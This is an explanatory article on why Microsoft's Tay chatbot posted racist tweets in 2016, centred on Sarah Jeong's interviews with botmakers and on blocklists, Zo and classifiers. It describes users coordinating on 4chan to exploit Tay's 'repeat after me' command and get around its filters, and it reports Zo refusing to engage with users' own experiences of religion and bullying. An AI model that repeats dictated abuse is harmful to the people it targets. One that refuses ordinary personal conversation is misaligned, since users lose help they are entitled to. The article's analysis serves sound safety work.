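# Sarah Jeong's 2016 article on why Microsoft's Tay chatbot turned racist

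## What was Tay, and what happened to it?

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it posted racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Two days after the launch, the journalist Sarah Jeong published an article about the failure, "How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist", in Motherboard, Vice's technology site. She had asked independent makers of Twitter bots what Microsoft did wrong, and they described precautions they routinely took.

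A Twitter bot is an account run by a program that writes and posts tweets, usually without a person approving them first. Many of the bots people made for fun in the 2010s posted scraps of generated verse or odd pictures on a schedule and didn't reply to anyone. Others replied to people who wrote to them. The people who make such bots, mostly as art, comedy or a hobby, are known as botmakers. Bots often get their language from a corpus, a body of text from which the program copies phrases or learns patterns. Some also learn from what users say to them after release, which helps shape their later replies.

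Tay was a Microsoft chatbot, a program that holds conversations, with its own Twitter account. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote an early one, Eliza, at MIT in 1966. As Shum, He and Li (2018) explain in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Eliza looked for patterns in a user's sentence and answered from hand-written scripts, so it could handle only a narrow range of conversation. Microsoft wanted Tay to chat about any topic, and no team can write scripts for every topic.

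### How Microsoft designed it

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay to "conduct research on conversational understanding", as The Washington Post reported in *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). They made it sound like a flippant 19-year-old American woman and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24 in the United States. Its profile described it as an "AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill". People could write to it on Twitter, in public or by direct message, and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It also played games, such as circling a face in a user's photo and posting a caption over it.

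According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained Tay before launch on anonymised public data and added material written by professional comedians. Tay was then meant to learn more from its conversations. BuzzFeed News's *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quotes the Microsoft researcher Kati London, who said in an interview before the release, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets". Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

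Microsoft gave few details beyond this. Outsiders did not learn how quickly one user's remark could affect Tay's replies to others, or whether it could within a day, which later made it hard to determine what had caused the offensive tweets.

### The precedent in China

Microsoft had reason to expect people to enjoy Tay. In May 2014 it had launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China, where it was available on the messaging services WeChat and QQ and the Twitter-like site Weibo. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team chose its personality for WeChat. They collected the conversations of millions of users and labelled each user as having a "desired" persona or not, based on whether their conversations contained things like swearing or bullying. Most users with the desired persona were young women, so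 the team wrote XiaoIce as a reliable and affectionate 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour.

The team measured success by the average number of conversational turns in a session. Most digital assistants are built to finish a task and stop, whereas XiaoIce was meant to keep people talking. GeekWire reported that a typical session lasted about five exchanges at the Chinese launch, and Zhou and colleagues later reported an average of 23 turns. The *New York Times* reporter John Markoff told a GeekWire conference in 2015 that a quarter of users had told XiaoIce "I love you".

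In the week of Tay's launch, Fortune put XiaoIce's audience at 15 million people on Weibo, and Microsoft put it at about 40 million users in all. The 660 million in the 2018 paper is a later figure. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like what happened to Tay.

That record was good evidence that a chatty, youthful bot could hold an audience, but weaker evidence of what a hostile audience could do. Microsoft later said it had wanted to find out whether such a bot would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture, a question about how much people would like it.

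### The sixteen hours

Tay went live on the morning of Wednesday 23 March and spent a few hours trading banter and weak jokes with a growing number of followers. According to Know Your Meme, a post linking to Tay's account appeared around 2 p.m. US Eastern time on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous message site 4chan, where users often baited strangers for fun. Users soon urged one another to flood Tay with racist, misogynist and antisemitic messages. Some users of 8chan, a similar site, joined in.

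Most of this early baiting was haphazard. Judging by the timestamps on saved posts, the discovery that did the most visible damage came nearly six hours after the first thread, when a Twitter user found that Tay would obey the words "repeat after me". Within about five minutes, somebody had posted instructions on /pol/.

When a user wrote "repeat after me" followed by some text, Tay posted that text from its own account. Anyone could use the command, and a screenshot of the resulting tweet gave no sign of who had written the words. BuzzFeed News reproduced one exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such things. The same user then tried the command and succeeded. So Tay's ordinary replies had some protection on that subject, but the command bypassed it. It is not publicly known whether the developers built the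 command in on purpose or it came about some other way.

One of Tay's tweets called for genocide, using slurs for Black people and for Jews. Others denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler, wished death on feminists, or blamed George W. Bush for the 11 September 2001 attacks while insulting Barack Obama in racist terms. The photograph game produced similar output once somebody sent in a picture of Hitler.

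Some of the offensive tweets were not repetitions. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) includes the account of a journalist who received a tweet about rape after doing little more than tease Tay about its taste in pop music. Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge, in *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also said it loved feminism. Tay praised the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner in one tweet and denied that she was a woman in another.

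Microsoft staff appear to have tried to steer Tay while it was still running. Users had tried to get it to endorse Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world, and at one point it seemed to agree with them. Later it began answering questions about Gamergate with near-identical sentences condemning the campaign and saying that all genders are equal. The Washington Post took the change as a sign that the team behind Tay, which included editorial staff, had stepped in. Another user still got Tay to insult the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate. Quinn posted a screenshot and wrote that any designer who was not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed.

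Just after midnight Eastern time, Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep after so many conversations. By then it had more than 50,000 followers. The Verge and MIT Technology Review both report that it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, while IEEE Spectrum gives more than 95,000. Over 16 hours, either figure averages about a hundred tweets a minute, far more than a team of people could have read before they were posted. It is less clear how many were offensive. IEEE Spectrum calls the proportion "troubling" but gives no number, and the tweets that became famous are the ones users chose to photograph. Microsoft spent hours on Thursday deleting the worst.

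On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and it tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. It then got stuck in a loop, posting several times a second that its reader was too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it offline again.

### Microsoft's account

On Thursday 24 March, Microsoft gave reporters two short explanations, one emphasizing how Tay learned and the other deliberate abuse by users. In an email to Business Insider, which The Verge reprinted, it described Tay as a machine learning project and attributed some "inappropriate" responses to the kinds of interaction people were having with it as it learned. In a message to eWeek, quoted in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

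Peter Lee, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft Research, published the company's full statement, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), on Friday 25 March. Lee apologised for the tweets and wrote that they did not represent Microsoft or the way it had designed Tay. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only once the company was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent".

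He then said that the team had beforehand "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups of people, and stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions. Sources inside the company had also told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters "for vulgarity and the like". Lee did not describe the filters, so a reader could not tell whether they included a blocklist, a list of words or word fragments that a program must not output. He said the stress tests were "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A test of whether well-meaning people enjoy a bot can go very well and reveal little about what happens when thousands of people set out to break it, although Lee maintained that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse.

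He wrote that the team wanted a broader public only after it was comfortable with the results, and that Twitter was "the logical place" to find one. There, he wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and the team had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The threads on 4chan support the word "coordinated", at least for the later part of the day. The description fits less well with the tweets that nobody had dictated, such as the one about Gervais.

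Lee never named the vulnerability. He wrote that engineers were hard at work on it and mentioned "words and images" among the results, but he did not refer to "repeat after me" or any other feature. The Washington Post pointed out the omission at the time. Most accounts since have assumed he meant the "repeat after me" command. That is the most likely reading, but outsiders could not check this or whether a single fix would have been enough.

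He wrote that Microsoft took full responsibility "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", but he also argued that no one could have expected it to foresee everything. AI systems, he wrote, feed off both good and bad interactions with people, so the difficulties are as much social as technical. Developers can try to close technical loopholes, but they "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". To get such a system right, they have to refine it with many people, "often in public forums", and proceed with caution. On this view, some failures like Tay's are to be expected while developers learn how people will behave.

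### Jeong's question

Jeong was well placed to doubt that. According to her biography for XOXO (2016), a festival where she spoke that year, she had trained as a lawyer and was a contributing editor at Motherboard, where she wrote about technology, policy and law. In 2015 she published *The Internet of Garbage*, a book about online harassment and platforms' failed attempts to get rid of it.

*What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) reprints the closing passage of Jeong's article, which it dates to 25 March, the same day as Lee's statement. Vice's *TayandYou* topic page gives the article the subtitle "What Microsoft could have learned from veteran botmakers on Twitter". The botmakers Jeong interviewed worked alone or nearly alone, without Microsoft's resources, and had been releasing bots to the same public for years. She wanted to know what they did before releasing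 a bot, and whether the same habits would have prevented Tay's failure. They thought Microsoft had skipped basic precautions.

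## What did Jeong's article say Microsoft should have done?

Jeong concluded that people who make bots should think through "the full range of possible outputs" and every way others could misuse the bot. Her sources said they blocked slurs, checked the text a bot would draw on, read samples of its output, and kept watching it once it was public. Jeong argued that Microsoft could have prevented the failure, since hobbyists already took these precautions, and she called not being racist an "incredibly low threshold" for a bot. Rob Dubbin, one of the botmakers, told her that what happened to Tay felt like "an unethical event" to people in the field.

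### The botmakers

Darius Kazemi, an internet artist, had been making Twitter bots since 2012. His bot Two Headlines took a headline from Google News and swapped in the subject of another, so that the Pope might make Microsoft a saint. The botmaker known as thricedotted was a graduate student in natural language processing, the computing field that deals with human language, and had made a bot that invented portmanteau words. Both discussed their work at a roundtable on Tay that the online magazine Autostraddle held two weeks after the launch.

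Parker Higgins made bots from library collections. When he released @pomological, he explained in *New bot* (Higgins, 2015) that it posted old watercolours of fruit from the US Department of Agriculture's library.

Dubbin wrote for *The Colbert Report*, a satirical American news programme. His bot *Real Human Praise* took lines from favourable film reviews, replaced the film-makers' names with those of Fox News presenters, and tweeted the result every two minutes. He had also built Olivia Taters, which was more like Tay than anything else the four had made. It tweeted as a teenage girl and replied to people who wrote to it. The blogger Molly White picked out a tweet about waking up and realising it was "not a morning, afternoon, or night person". When Twitter suspended the account, its fans protested on the site, according to International Business Times' *Twitter Suspends Beloved Teenage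 Bot 'Olivia'*.

All four were judging Microsoft's work from outside. In the closing passage that Rosenberg reprinted, thricedotted said the team had "surely" worked with Twitter data and "surely" knew what it contained, yet had put in "absolutely no safeguards". thricedotted inferred this from Tay's tweets, and it conflicts with Lee's statement of the same day, which mentioned filtering and stress tests. The passages that other sites reprinted from the article include no reply from Microsoft. The botmakers had also worked mostly with simpler programs. Kazemi told Jeong that most of his bots did not interact with people directly.

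### Before release

Higgins suggested the simplest precaution, which was to block slurs. He told Jeong that this was easy: "You just add one more line" (quoted in Tan, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*). The extra line of code compares each tweet with a blocklist before the program posts it. Botmakers did not have to compile the list themselves, because Kazemi had published one in 2013.

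Botmakers knew that a blocklist could not make a bot inoffensive. In *Ethical bot-making*, a set of guidelines for other botmakers, mewo2 called word filters "a crude tool" but still recommended them, and argued that people forgive a bot that accidentally implies something unpleasant much more readily than one that repeats a slur.

Thricedotted thought the trouble began earlier, with the corpus, and said nobody should let an algorithm "mindlessly devour" data they had not vetted "even a little bit". A program that learns from human writing picks up abuse the same way it picks up grammar and slang. At the roundtable, the host gave the example of a bot trained on everything in Reddit, whose boards range from make-up advice to open racism. She said the bot would reproduce that whole range unless its designer accounted for it.

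Tay learned language from two sources, which call for different kinds of vetting. Microsoft's engineers could take as long as they liked to inspect the public training data before launch. Users' messages came in after launch, quickly and from strangers, so anyone vetting them would have had to do so continuously or keep them from the bot until someone had reviewed them.

Kazemi also said that before releasing something like Tay, the makers should have generated "a million iterations" and skimmed as much of the output as they could. Whenever they found something they disliked, they should have gone back and tried to "design it out".

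A million outputs is about ten times as many tweets as Tay posted while it was public. Nobody could read them all, since at one a second it would take more than eleven days without a break, but skimming a small sample finds common faults quickly. If one output in a thousand is offensive, a person who skims a random 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, because the chance of seeing none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 per cent. Skimming will probably miss rare faults. If one output in 100,000 is offensive, the same reader has only a 3 per cent chance of seeing one, although a bot that posts 96,000 tweets will produce about one on average.

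The method is also simpler for a bot that only posts than for one that replies. Two Headlines needed only the day's news. To test Tay this way, somebody would have had to supply a million messages for it to answer, and friendly messages would have revealed little about how it would respond to hostile users.

Kazemi designed a fault out of his bot Two Headlines. He told the roundtable that he had expected to need hardly any filtering, because professional news sites do not put slurs in their headlines. Then he noticed that some fans especially enjoyed results like "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress", where the joke depended on finding a man in a dress ridiculous. Neither a vetted corpus nor a blocklist would have caught this, because the source headlines and every word in the combined one were harmless. He wrote code that estimated the genders of the old and new subjects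 from their first names, and if they differed, the bot discarded the joke and made another. Kazemi acknowledged that the method was imperfect and still assumed two genders, but it removed a type of joke that he would not have told himself. He discovered the problem from the audience's reaction after the bot was public, which suggests that reading samples beforehand could not replace watching a bot in use.

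Sometimes the botmakers decided not to build a bot at all. Higgins had hoped to make one from popular songs of around 1900 whose sheet music the New York Public Library had digitised. It would have been an "iterator" bot, which posts the items in a collection one at a time. He dropped the idea because much of the music turned out to be extremely racist. Higgins (2016) noted in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard* that he had not told the story publicly before Jeong's article.

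Higgins could have defended the bot as a historical archive. *Ethical bot-making* allows some room for this defense. In mewo2's view, slurs are probably excusable in a bot that recites *Huckleberry Finn*, but less so in one that builds random sentences from the novel's vocabulary. Higgins's bot would have been closer to the first kind, but he still rejected it. He told Jeong that the music had been acceptable in its day, "but that's not what I would want my bot to say".

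### After release

Dubbin's account of Olivia Taters, partly reprinted by the blog Boing Boing, described the work that continues after a bot is launched. Olivia replied only to people who followed it, so anyone it addressed had agreed to hear from a bot. This rule was well established before Tay. In *Basic Twitter bot etiquette*, Kazemi (2013) had told beginners to make a bot "an entirely opt-in experience". It should not mention or follow people who had not chosen to deal with it, or post under hashtags that other people were already using.

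An opt-in rule limits who hears from a bot but not what it says, so Dubbin also used filters. He had to keep adjusting them because, he told Jeong, he would have one in place and then Olivia would "find something to say that got around it". He attributed this to the way algorithms work. When an offensive tweet got through, he deleted it by hand. Most of the botmakers Jeong interviewed did the same, but Dubbin seemed to do it more often. "It takes effort and policing at a small scale," he said.

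That last phrase helps to explain why Tay's output shocked him. He could not believe that anyone would let a bot "tweet ten thousand times an hour" and expect not to regret it. Tay actually averaged about 6,000 tweets an hour, but deleting tweets by hand was impractical at that rate too. Microsoft had chosen that pace, and could have let Tay talk to fewer people at first or made it post more slowly until its staff could keep up with what it was saying.

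Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer whose bot @everyword tweeted the words of the English language one by one over seven years, reached a similar conclusion at the roundtable. She argued that whether language does harm depends on intention and context, while a program has only the words and whatever context its makers can turn into data. She concluded that no program can always produce harmless language, and that nobody should expect to "set it and forget it" with a bot as wide-ranging as Tay.

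Kazemi told Jeong that he also took "great care" to make his bots seem "as inhuman and alien as possible", because any cruel remarks that slipped through would hurt less coming from an obvious machine. He still held himself responsible for those remarks. Microsoft had done the opposite by giving Tay the persona of a young woman.

Not all the botmakers followed Kazemi on this point. Dubbin had given Olivia a teenage girl's voice too, and Motherboard's *The User Experience Researcher Who Was Fooled by a Twitter Bot*, published a week after Jeong's article, is an interview with a woman who believed for about a month that Olivia was a real person. She had seen only a handful of its tweets, which other people had passed on, and had never talked with it. In Motherboard's *Botifesto*, published a month before Tay's launch, Woolley, boyd and colleagues (2016) listed Olivia and Two Headlines among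 the bots that were charming because they were not convincingly human on a close look. Dubbin's practice suggests that he accepted human-sounding bots if their makers kept them small and supervised them closely.

At the roundtable, Kazemi suggested an approach that would have suited a bot like Tay better, which was to attach a note to each tweet explaining how the bot had learned to say it. Anyone who saw a screenshot of a "repeat after me" tweet could then have seen that another user had dictated the words. This would have been harder to do for tweets Tay composed itself because, as thricedotted pointed out, people cannot easily make sense of what a deep learning system has learned.

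### The maker's responsibility

Higgins compared a bot to a child. He told Jeong that the bot was not him and people should not read it as him, "but it's something that I'm responsible for". This was a common view among botmakers. mewo2, whose *Ethical bot-making* drew on ideas from the community, especially members of its chat group, #botALLY, wrote that "ultimate responsibility" for a bot's behaviour lay with its creator, whatever its persona.

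The warning in the same guidelines that best fits Tay is about unvetted data from the internet, which mewo2 called risky in any bot and "doubly" so in one that interacts with its audience by "regurgitating supplied text or images". mewo2 advised makers of such bots to imagine how someone could use them to harass people. The reprinted parts of Jeong's article include no rule against repeating users' words, although her general advice to consider every possible misuse would cover it. The guidelines are undated, and mewo2 said only that they were written after "some horrendous mess-up or other", so they are better evidence of what botmakers believed than of what Microsoft could have read before launch.

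The AI developer Alex Champandard tweeted that blaming bot makers for such interactions would halt progress in creative AI: "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" The AI researcher Joanna Bryson quoted his tweet in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (Bryson, 2016) and replied that Photoshop is a product people use to make things of their own, whereas Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had made and had invited many people to talk to. The Photoshop comparison is strongest for the "repeat after me" tweets, because users wrote the text. Even then, Microsoft's bot published the words from Microsoft's account, and the makers of Photoshop do not publish their customers' pictures as their own.

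Bryson agreed with Jeong's botmakers about the standard Microsoft should have met. She wrote that the company "certainly should have known better" because the established state of the art was higher. But she praised it for taking full responsibility. She contrasted Microsoft with the researcher Tony Veale, who by her account had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his Twitter bots did not understand agency.

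Woolley and colleagues, a group that included Parrish, were more hesitant. They thought makers had a duty to release bots thoughtfully and to examine the values built into them. But they warned that blaming the person behind a bot "can be sorely misplaced", because some artists deliberately build bots to do things they cannot foresee. Their example was the Random Darknet Shopper, which a Swiss art collective programmed to spend $100 a week on random items from an online black market. It bought the drug MDMA, and police seized it. The artists said they took responsibility for what it did, and the prosecutor dropped the charges because of the public interest in the questions the work raised.

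The botmakers and Microsoft disagreed most about what to do when a maker cannot foresee everything. For Lee, this was a reason to refine AI systems carefully in public and learn from mistakes. mewo2 had heard people defend other bots with a similar argument, that nobody can prevent all harm, but concluded that if makers cannot do what they want without hurting people, "sometimes we shouldn't do what we want to do". By that standard, Microsoft's uncertainty about how strangers would treat Tay was a reason to keep it away from them for longer.

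### Twitter as a shared space

Dubbin's other principle was that botmakers should respect Twitter as a "commons" where people are "humans to each other", without "trampling all over it to spray your art on people", he told Jeong. His opt-in rule follows from this, because a bot that intrudes on a conversation makes people who never asked for it put up with its mistakes, however much its maker and fans enjoy it.

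Automation makes such intrusions worse. A person who tells a bad joke can apologise and move on, mewo2 observed, but a bot may repeat it hundreds of times a day for years. A bot called Robot J McCarthy interrupted conversations that mentioned communism or socialism with put-downs in the style of a 1950s anti-communist. It did this about two and a half million times, and mewo2 had yet to find anyone who didn't find it annoying.

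Parrish urged makers to ask who "gets to be in the audience" of a bot. She said that makers who never ask end up making it for "people who are just like me". She spoke from experience, since her work required her to try things like Tay and she found that their makers had not had her in mind. She was grateful for Kazemi's change to Two Headlines because it let her enjoy that bot again.

### How readers received the article

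The first responses that survive online were favourable. Boing Boing contrasted Microsoft's "bewildered apology" with the reaction of botmakers, who had been "facepalming almost from the first instant", and wrote that the company had neglected even the most basic precautions. Outsiders could not establish that from Tay's tweets. Higgins recommended the whole article, for which he was a source. Rosenberg posted its ending on his blog on 6 April without adding his own argument.

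Two writers extended Jeong's argument. Tan, in the technology magazine *Model View Culture*, compared Microsoft to a parent who sends a child out alone, assuming everyone it meets will be kind. She attributed the oversight partly to the industry's mostly white, mostly male developers, who were less likely to expect abuse. Ben Werdmuller, who linked to the article on his blog, thought its lesson applied well beyond bots, writing that "all networked software authors need to think about these issues".

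## How does a botmaker's blocklist work, and what does it miss?

A blocklist matches words by their spelling. It reliably stops known slurs, but it also rejects harmless words that contain the same string of letters and lets through abuse written in ordinary language.

### Matching fragments

Kazemi kept a "badwords" file for his early bots and copied it from one project to the next. In September 2013 he turned the file into wordfilter, a small module that other programmers could install with a single command. Kazemi (2013) explained in *New npm package for bot-makers* that a bot using found text or random dictionary words may say something terrible. He thought no filter could be perfect, so his rule of thumb was that his bots should not say anything he wouldn't say himself.

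Wordfilter does not write or post tweets. A bot gives it a piece of text, and it returns "true" if the text contains a listed fragment and "false" if not. The bot's own code then decides what to do. Usually it throws a rejected tweet away and generates another:

```
repeat:
    candidate = generate_tweet()
    text = lowercase(candidate)
    if no listed fragment appears anywhere in text:
        post(candidate)
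        stop
```

Wordfilter ignores capitalization, and lower-casing text is a simple way to do this. The module's documentation, dariusk's *wordfilter* (dariusk is Kazemi's username), also shows how to change the list. Once a botmaker adds "zebra", the module flags the sentence "this string has zebra in it" until the botmaker removes the word.

Kazemi chose to search for fragments anywhere in the text because people constantly coin new slurs by joining an old one to another word. A filter that compared only whole words would miss each new compound until somebody added it, and he wrote that he couldn't possibly keep up. Searching for fragments also makes wordfilter reject harmless words. It rejects "homogenous" because it contains "homo", and "Pakistan" because its first four letters are a slur for people of South Asian origin, so a bot using Kazemi's list can't tweet that Pakistan has won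 a cricket match. Kazemi accepted these false positives (harmless text that a filter rejects) to avoid false negatives (harmful text that it lets through).

Kazemi deliberately left ordinary swear words off the list. It covers racist, sexist and ableist terms, which he calls "words of oppression", and he promised that "shit" and "fuck" would never be on it. Another bot, @fuckeveryword, tweeted "fuck" in front of each word in an English dictionary, and Twitter suspended it soon after it reached a racial slur under N. According to The Outline's *The bot that tweeted "fuck" in front of every word was doomed*, one of its makers argued that removing slurs would have undercut the concept. With wordfilter, the bot could have kept swearing and skipped the slur, though it would also have skipped "homogenous". Kazemi told Motherboard that keeping his bots from ever using the N-word was "just a baseline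 thing".

A list also reflects what its maker knows. In *Poem Bot*, Howard describes a bot that tweeted lines from old poems. Early in its development, it posted one that contained a racial slur. Howard wrote a list of slurs to screen the poems but could write one only for English, so the bot could tweet only English poems. It began tweeting in other languages after Howard found a public list that covered them. That list included swear words Howard didn't mind and probably lacked some common slurs, but Howard thought it went "a long way" towards keeping damaging poems off the account.

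Deliberately disguised words are harder to block. If someone replaces a letter with a digit or puts spaces between the letters, the listed fragment no longer matches unless the botmaker has also listed that spelling. This matters less for a bot that draws on newspaper headlines than for one that repeats what strangers type.

### Filtering by meaning

Some botmakers tried to filter by meaning instead, which can also fail. In *RE: @blessthisdoobie tweeted a slur*, the botmaker Hatkirby explains how a rhyming bot posted the N-word despite a filter against ethnic slurs. The bot chose its words from a database that stored each meaning separately and tagged some of them as slurs. It picked an obscure verb spelled the same as the N-word, which had no tag because the verb was not a slur. A plain spelling check would have prevented the tweet. Hatkirby changed the rule to exclude any word spelled the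 same as a slur and widened it to cover other derogatory terms, even though this removed a few innocent words.

Kazemi had the opposite problem with the man-in-a-dress jokes that Two Headlines made, because every word in them was harmless. Kazemi (2013) explained in *New Twitter bot* that the program chose its two subjects at random from different categories of Google News. It did not check how the new name fitted the headline.

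Kazemi estimated that about one joke in 200 was of this kind. *Transphobic joke detection* (Kazemi, 2015) describes the check on names, which he added in June 2015, almost two years after launching the bot. The code assumes that the first word of each topic is a first name. It acts only when a database of real names gives a clear gender for both names, so an ambiguous name such as Casey does not trigger it.

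The code doesn't examine the rest of the headline. It would reject a swap between a man and a woman in a story about interest rates, where gender doesn't matter. It once rejected replacing "Star Wars" with "Sean Combs" because the database listed Star as a woman's name. It can also miss the jokes Kazemi wanted to stop, for example when a headline gives only a surname that the database doesn't recognise. He said the code didn't cover every transphobic joke the bot might make and would make no sense outside Two Headlines.

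Kazemi was willing to throw away ten jokes that might have been good to catch one that was definitely bad. If one joke in 200 is bad and the filter discards ten others to catch it, the bot loses 11 of every 200 jokes, or 5.5 per cent. Botmakers could use such blunt filters because followers lose almost nothing: the program can make another joke at once, and nobody was waiting for the first. Wrongly blocking a reply matters more in a conversation, where a person has said something and expects a relevant answer.

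### The case against word lists

The fullest criticism of blocklists came from Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018), three researchers in human-computer interaction. Kenton O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research. In *Let's Talk About Race*, they cite Jeong's article among their evidence that botmakers could hardly believe Microsoft had released Tay without a blocklist. They then question whether a blocklist deserves so much confidence, using wordfilter as their example.

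They object first that the list removes "Pakistan". It "isn't just a word, it's an entire country", they write, and a bot that can never name it makes the country and its diaspora invisible. Kazemi had counted it among "a few words" he could do without, alongside "homogenous". For a Pakistani user, losing "Pakistan" is very different from losing "homogenous", and every bot that uses the list repeats the omission.

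A botmaker could fix this case by making an exception for the country's name before checking for the slur. Deleting the fragment from the list would also let the slur through. Makers of other filters have reconsidered some of their choices. Those behind the filter bad-words removed "gay" from its list in March 2019, according to the change log on Yarn, a catalogue of JavaScript packages. But somebody has to notice each mistake, and the people most likely to notice are those the filter excludes.

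Schlesinger and colleagues' second objection would apply even to a perfect list. People avoid certain words because they have learned the history of cruelty behind them, and a program that deletes those words learns none of it. The researchers quote the novelist Gloria Naylor, who recalled how Black people in her grandmother's living room took the N-word from white speakers and gave it meanings of their own. The same word can express contempt or affection, depending on the setting. Naylor added that if white people had stopped saying the word, nobody in that room would have believed they had stopped thinking it. The researchers conclude that deleting a slur does not eliminate racism.

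The researchers give an example from their own conversation with Zo, the chatbot that Microsoft released after Tay. They told it about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they asked what it thought, Zo replied with "Choctaw", the name of a Native American people from a different part of the continent. The word is not a slur and would be harmless in most sentences, but the researchers found the reply disrespectful because it treated one Indigenous nation as interchangeable with another.

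Schlesinger and colleagues want developers to collect conversations in which people discuss race in many different ways, and to train bots on them. They admit that this takes money, time and labour, which they say the technology industry has plenty of. Hobbyists don't have those resources, and Higgins's "one more line" of code was attractive partly because anyone could add it.

Botmakers had already conceded much of the criticism of blocklists, and mewo2 recommended word filters despite calling them crude. Schlesinger and colleagues call removing words "at best, a partial solution", but they do not suggest that bots should be free to post slurs. The botmakers have the better case for using a blocklist as a minimum precaution, since it stops the most recognisable abuse and barely restricts a bot that only posts jokes. The researchers' objection is stronger for a chatbot meant to talk about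 anything.

### Zo and forbidden subjects

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, nine months after withdrawing Tay. Zo had a similar teenage persona but avoided contentious subjects. Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016) took its headline from an early tester, who found that Zo handled ordinary conversation well but struggled with politics. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo declined to discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. After it had turned down politics four times, the reporter asked what it wanted to talk about, and it suggested who invented the first pickle.

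Avoiding party-political arguments may be reasonable for a bot aimed at teenagers, but the more serious failures came when users mentioned their own lives. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes more than a year of conversations with Zo. When the writer typed "I get bullied sometimes", Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she added that it was for being Muslim, Zo either said it had no interest in chatting about religion or told her to stop talking politics. It dismissed a remark about a song played at her bar mitzvah, but replied to "We have church on Sunday" as an ordinary plan. If she persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo eventually left the conversation.

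Microsoft told Quartz that it used machine learning, "semantic models", rules and human intervention, so Zo relied on more than a word list. Still, adding one word to a sentence could make Zo respond with a refusal instead of sympathy, as a filter with no sense of context would. Zo also accepted mentions of church but not of a bar mitzvah, so a precaution against antisemitism made the bot less welcoming to Jewish teenagers. Microsoft declined to explain why. Shortly after Quartz asked about these problems, Zo became less hostile to some terms, though it still tried to change the subject when the writer mentioned Jews or Arabs.

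Despite all this caution, Zo still commented on religion. In 2017, when a BuzzFeed News reporter asked about healthcare, it replied in its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent". It also gave an opinion on Osama bin Laden's capture when the reporter sent only bin Laden's name. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had taken action to prevent them. An innocent question can produce an offensive answer, as in the healthcare exchange, so a botmaker has to check the bot's replies as well as users' messages. Checking for slurs would not have caught this reply, because "very violent" contains none.

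### Trained classifiers

Chatbot makers now commonly use trained classifiers to judge whole sentences in the user's message, the bot's reply or both. A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled, for instance as abusive or acceptable, and then estimates how likely new text is to belong to each group. Because it uses combinations of words, it can in principle allow a sentence about being bullied for being Muslim and reject an attack on Muslims that contains no slur.

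Researchers are still extending this approach to abuse that existing rules miss. In *Automated Detection of Mainstreamed Transphobic Content on YouTube*, Channon and Mathieson (2025) tested a classifier on more than 49,000 comments from five channels known for transphobic material. They identified nine transphobic narratives that were common there but too mild to break content moderation policies. Kazemi's check on first names could not have recognised these narratives because it compared only the subjects of two headlines.

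A maker can combine the two methods by rejecting any reply that contains a listed slur and sending the rest to a classifier. The list gives predictable results for the few words the bot should never use, and it can be short because it no longer has to block whole subjects. The classifier returns a probability, so the maker must still choose the score at which to reject a reply. Lowering that threshold lets less abuse through but turns away more people like Quartz's bullied Muslim girl.

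## Would the botmakers' safeguards have stopped Tay?

A blocklist applied to every outgoing tweet would have stopped some of Tay's worst posts, including the call for genocide, because they contained slurs. It would have let through the Holocaust denial and the remark about Ricky Gervais, which used ordinary words. Microsoft would have needed people to read tweets before Tay posted them to catch those reliably.

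### The safeguards Tay had

Thricedotted's remark that Microsoft had put in "absolutely no safeguards" was too strong. The botmakers are also quoted as acknowledging that the company had prepared for a few mishaps, and the evidence fits this milder claim better. Lee mentioned a "lot of filtering" in his statement, and The Verge found that Microsoft's website described Tay's training data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered".

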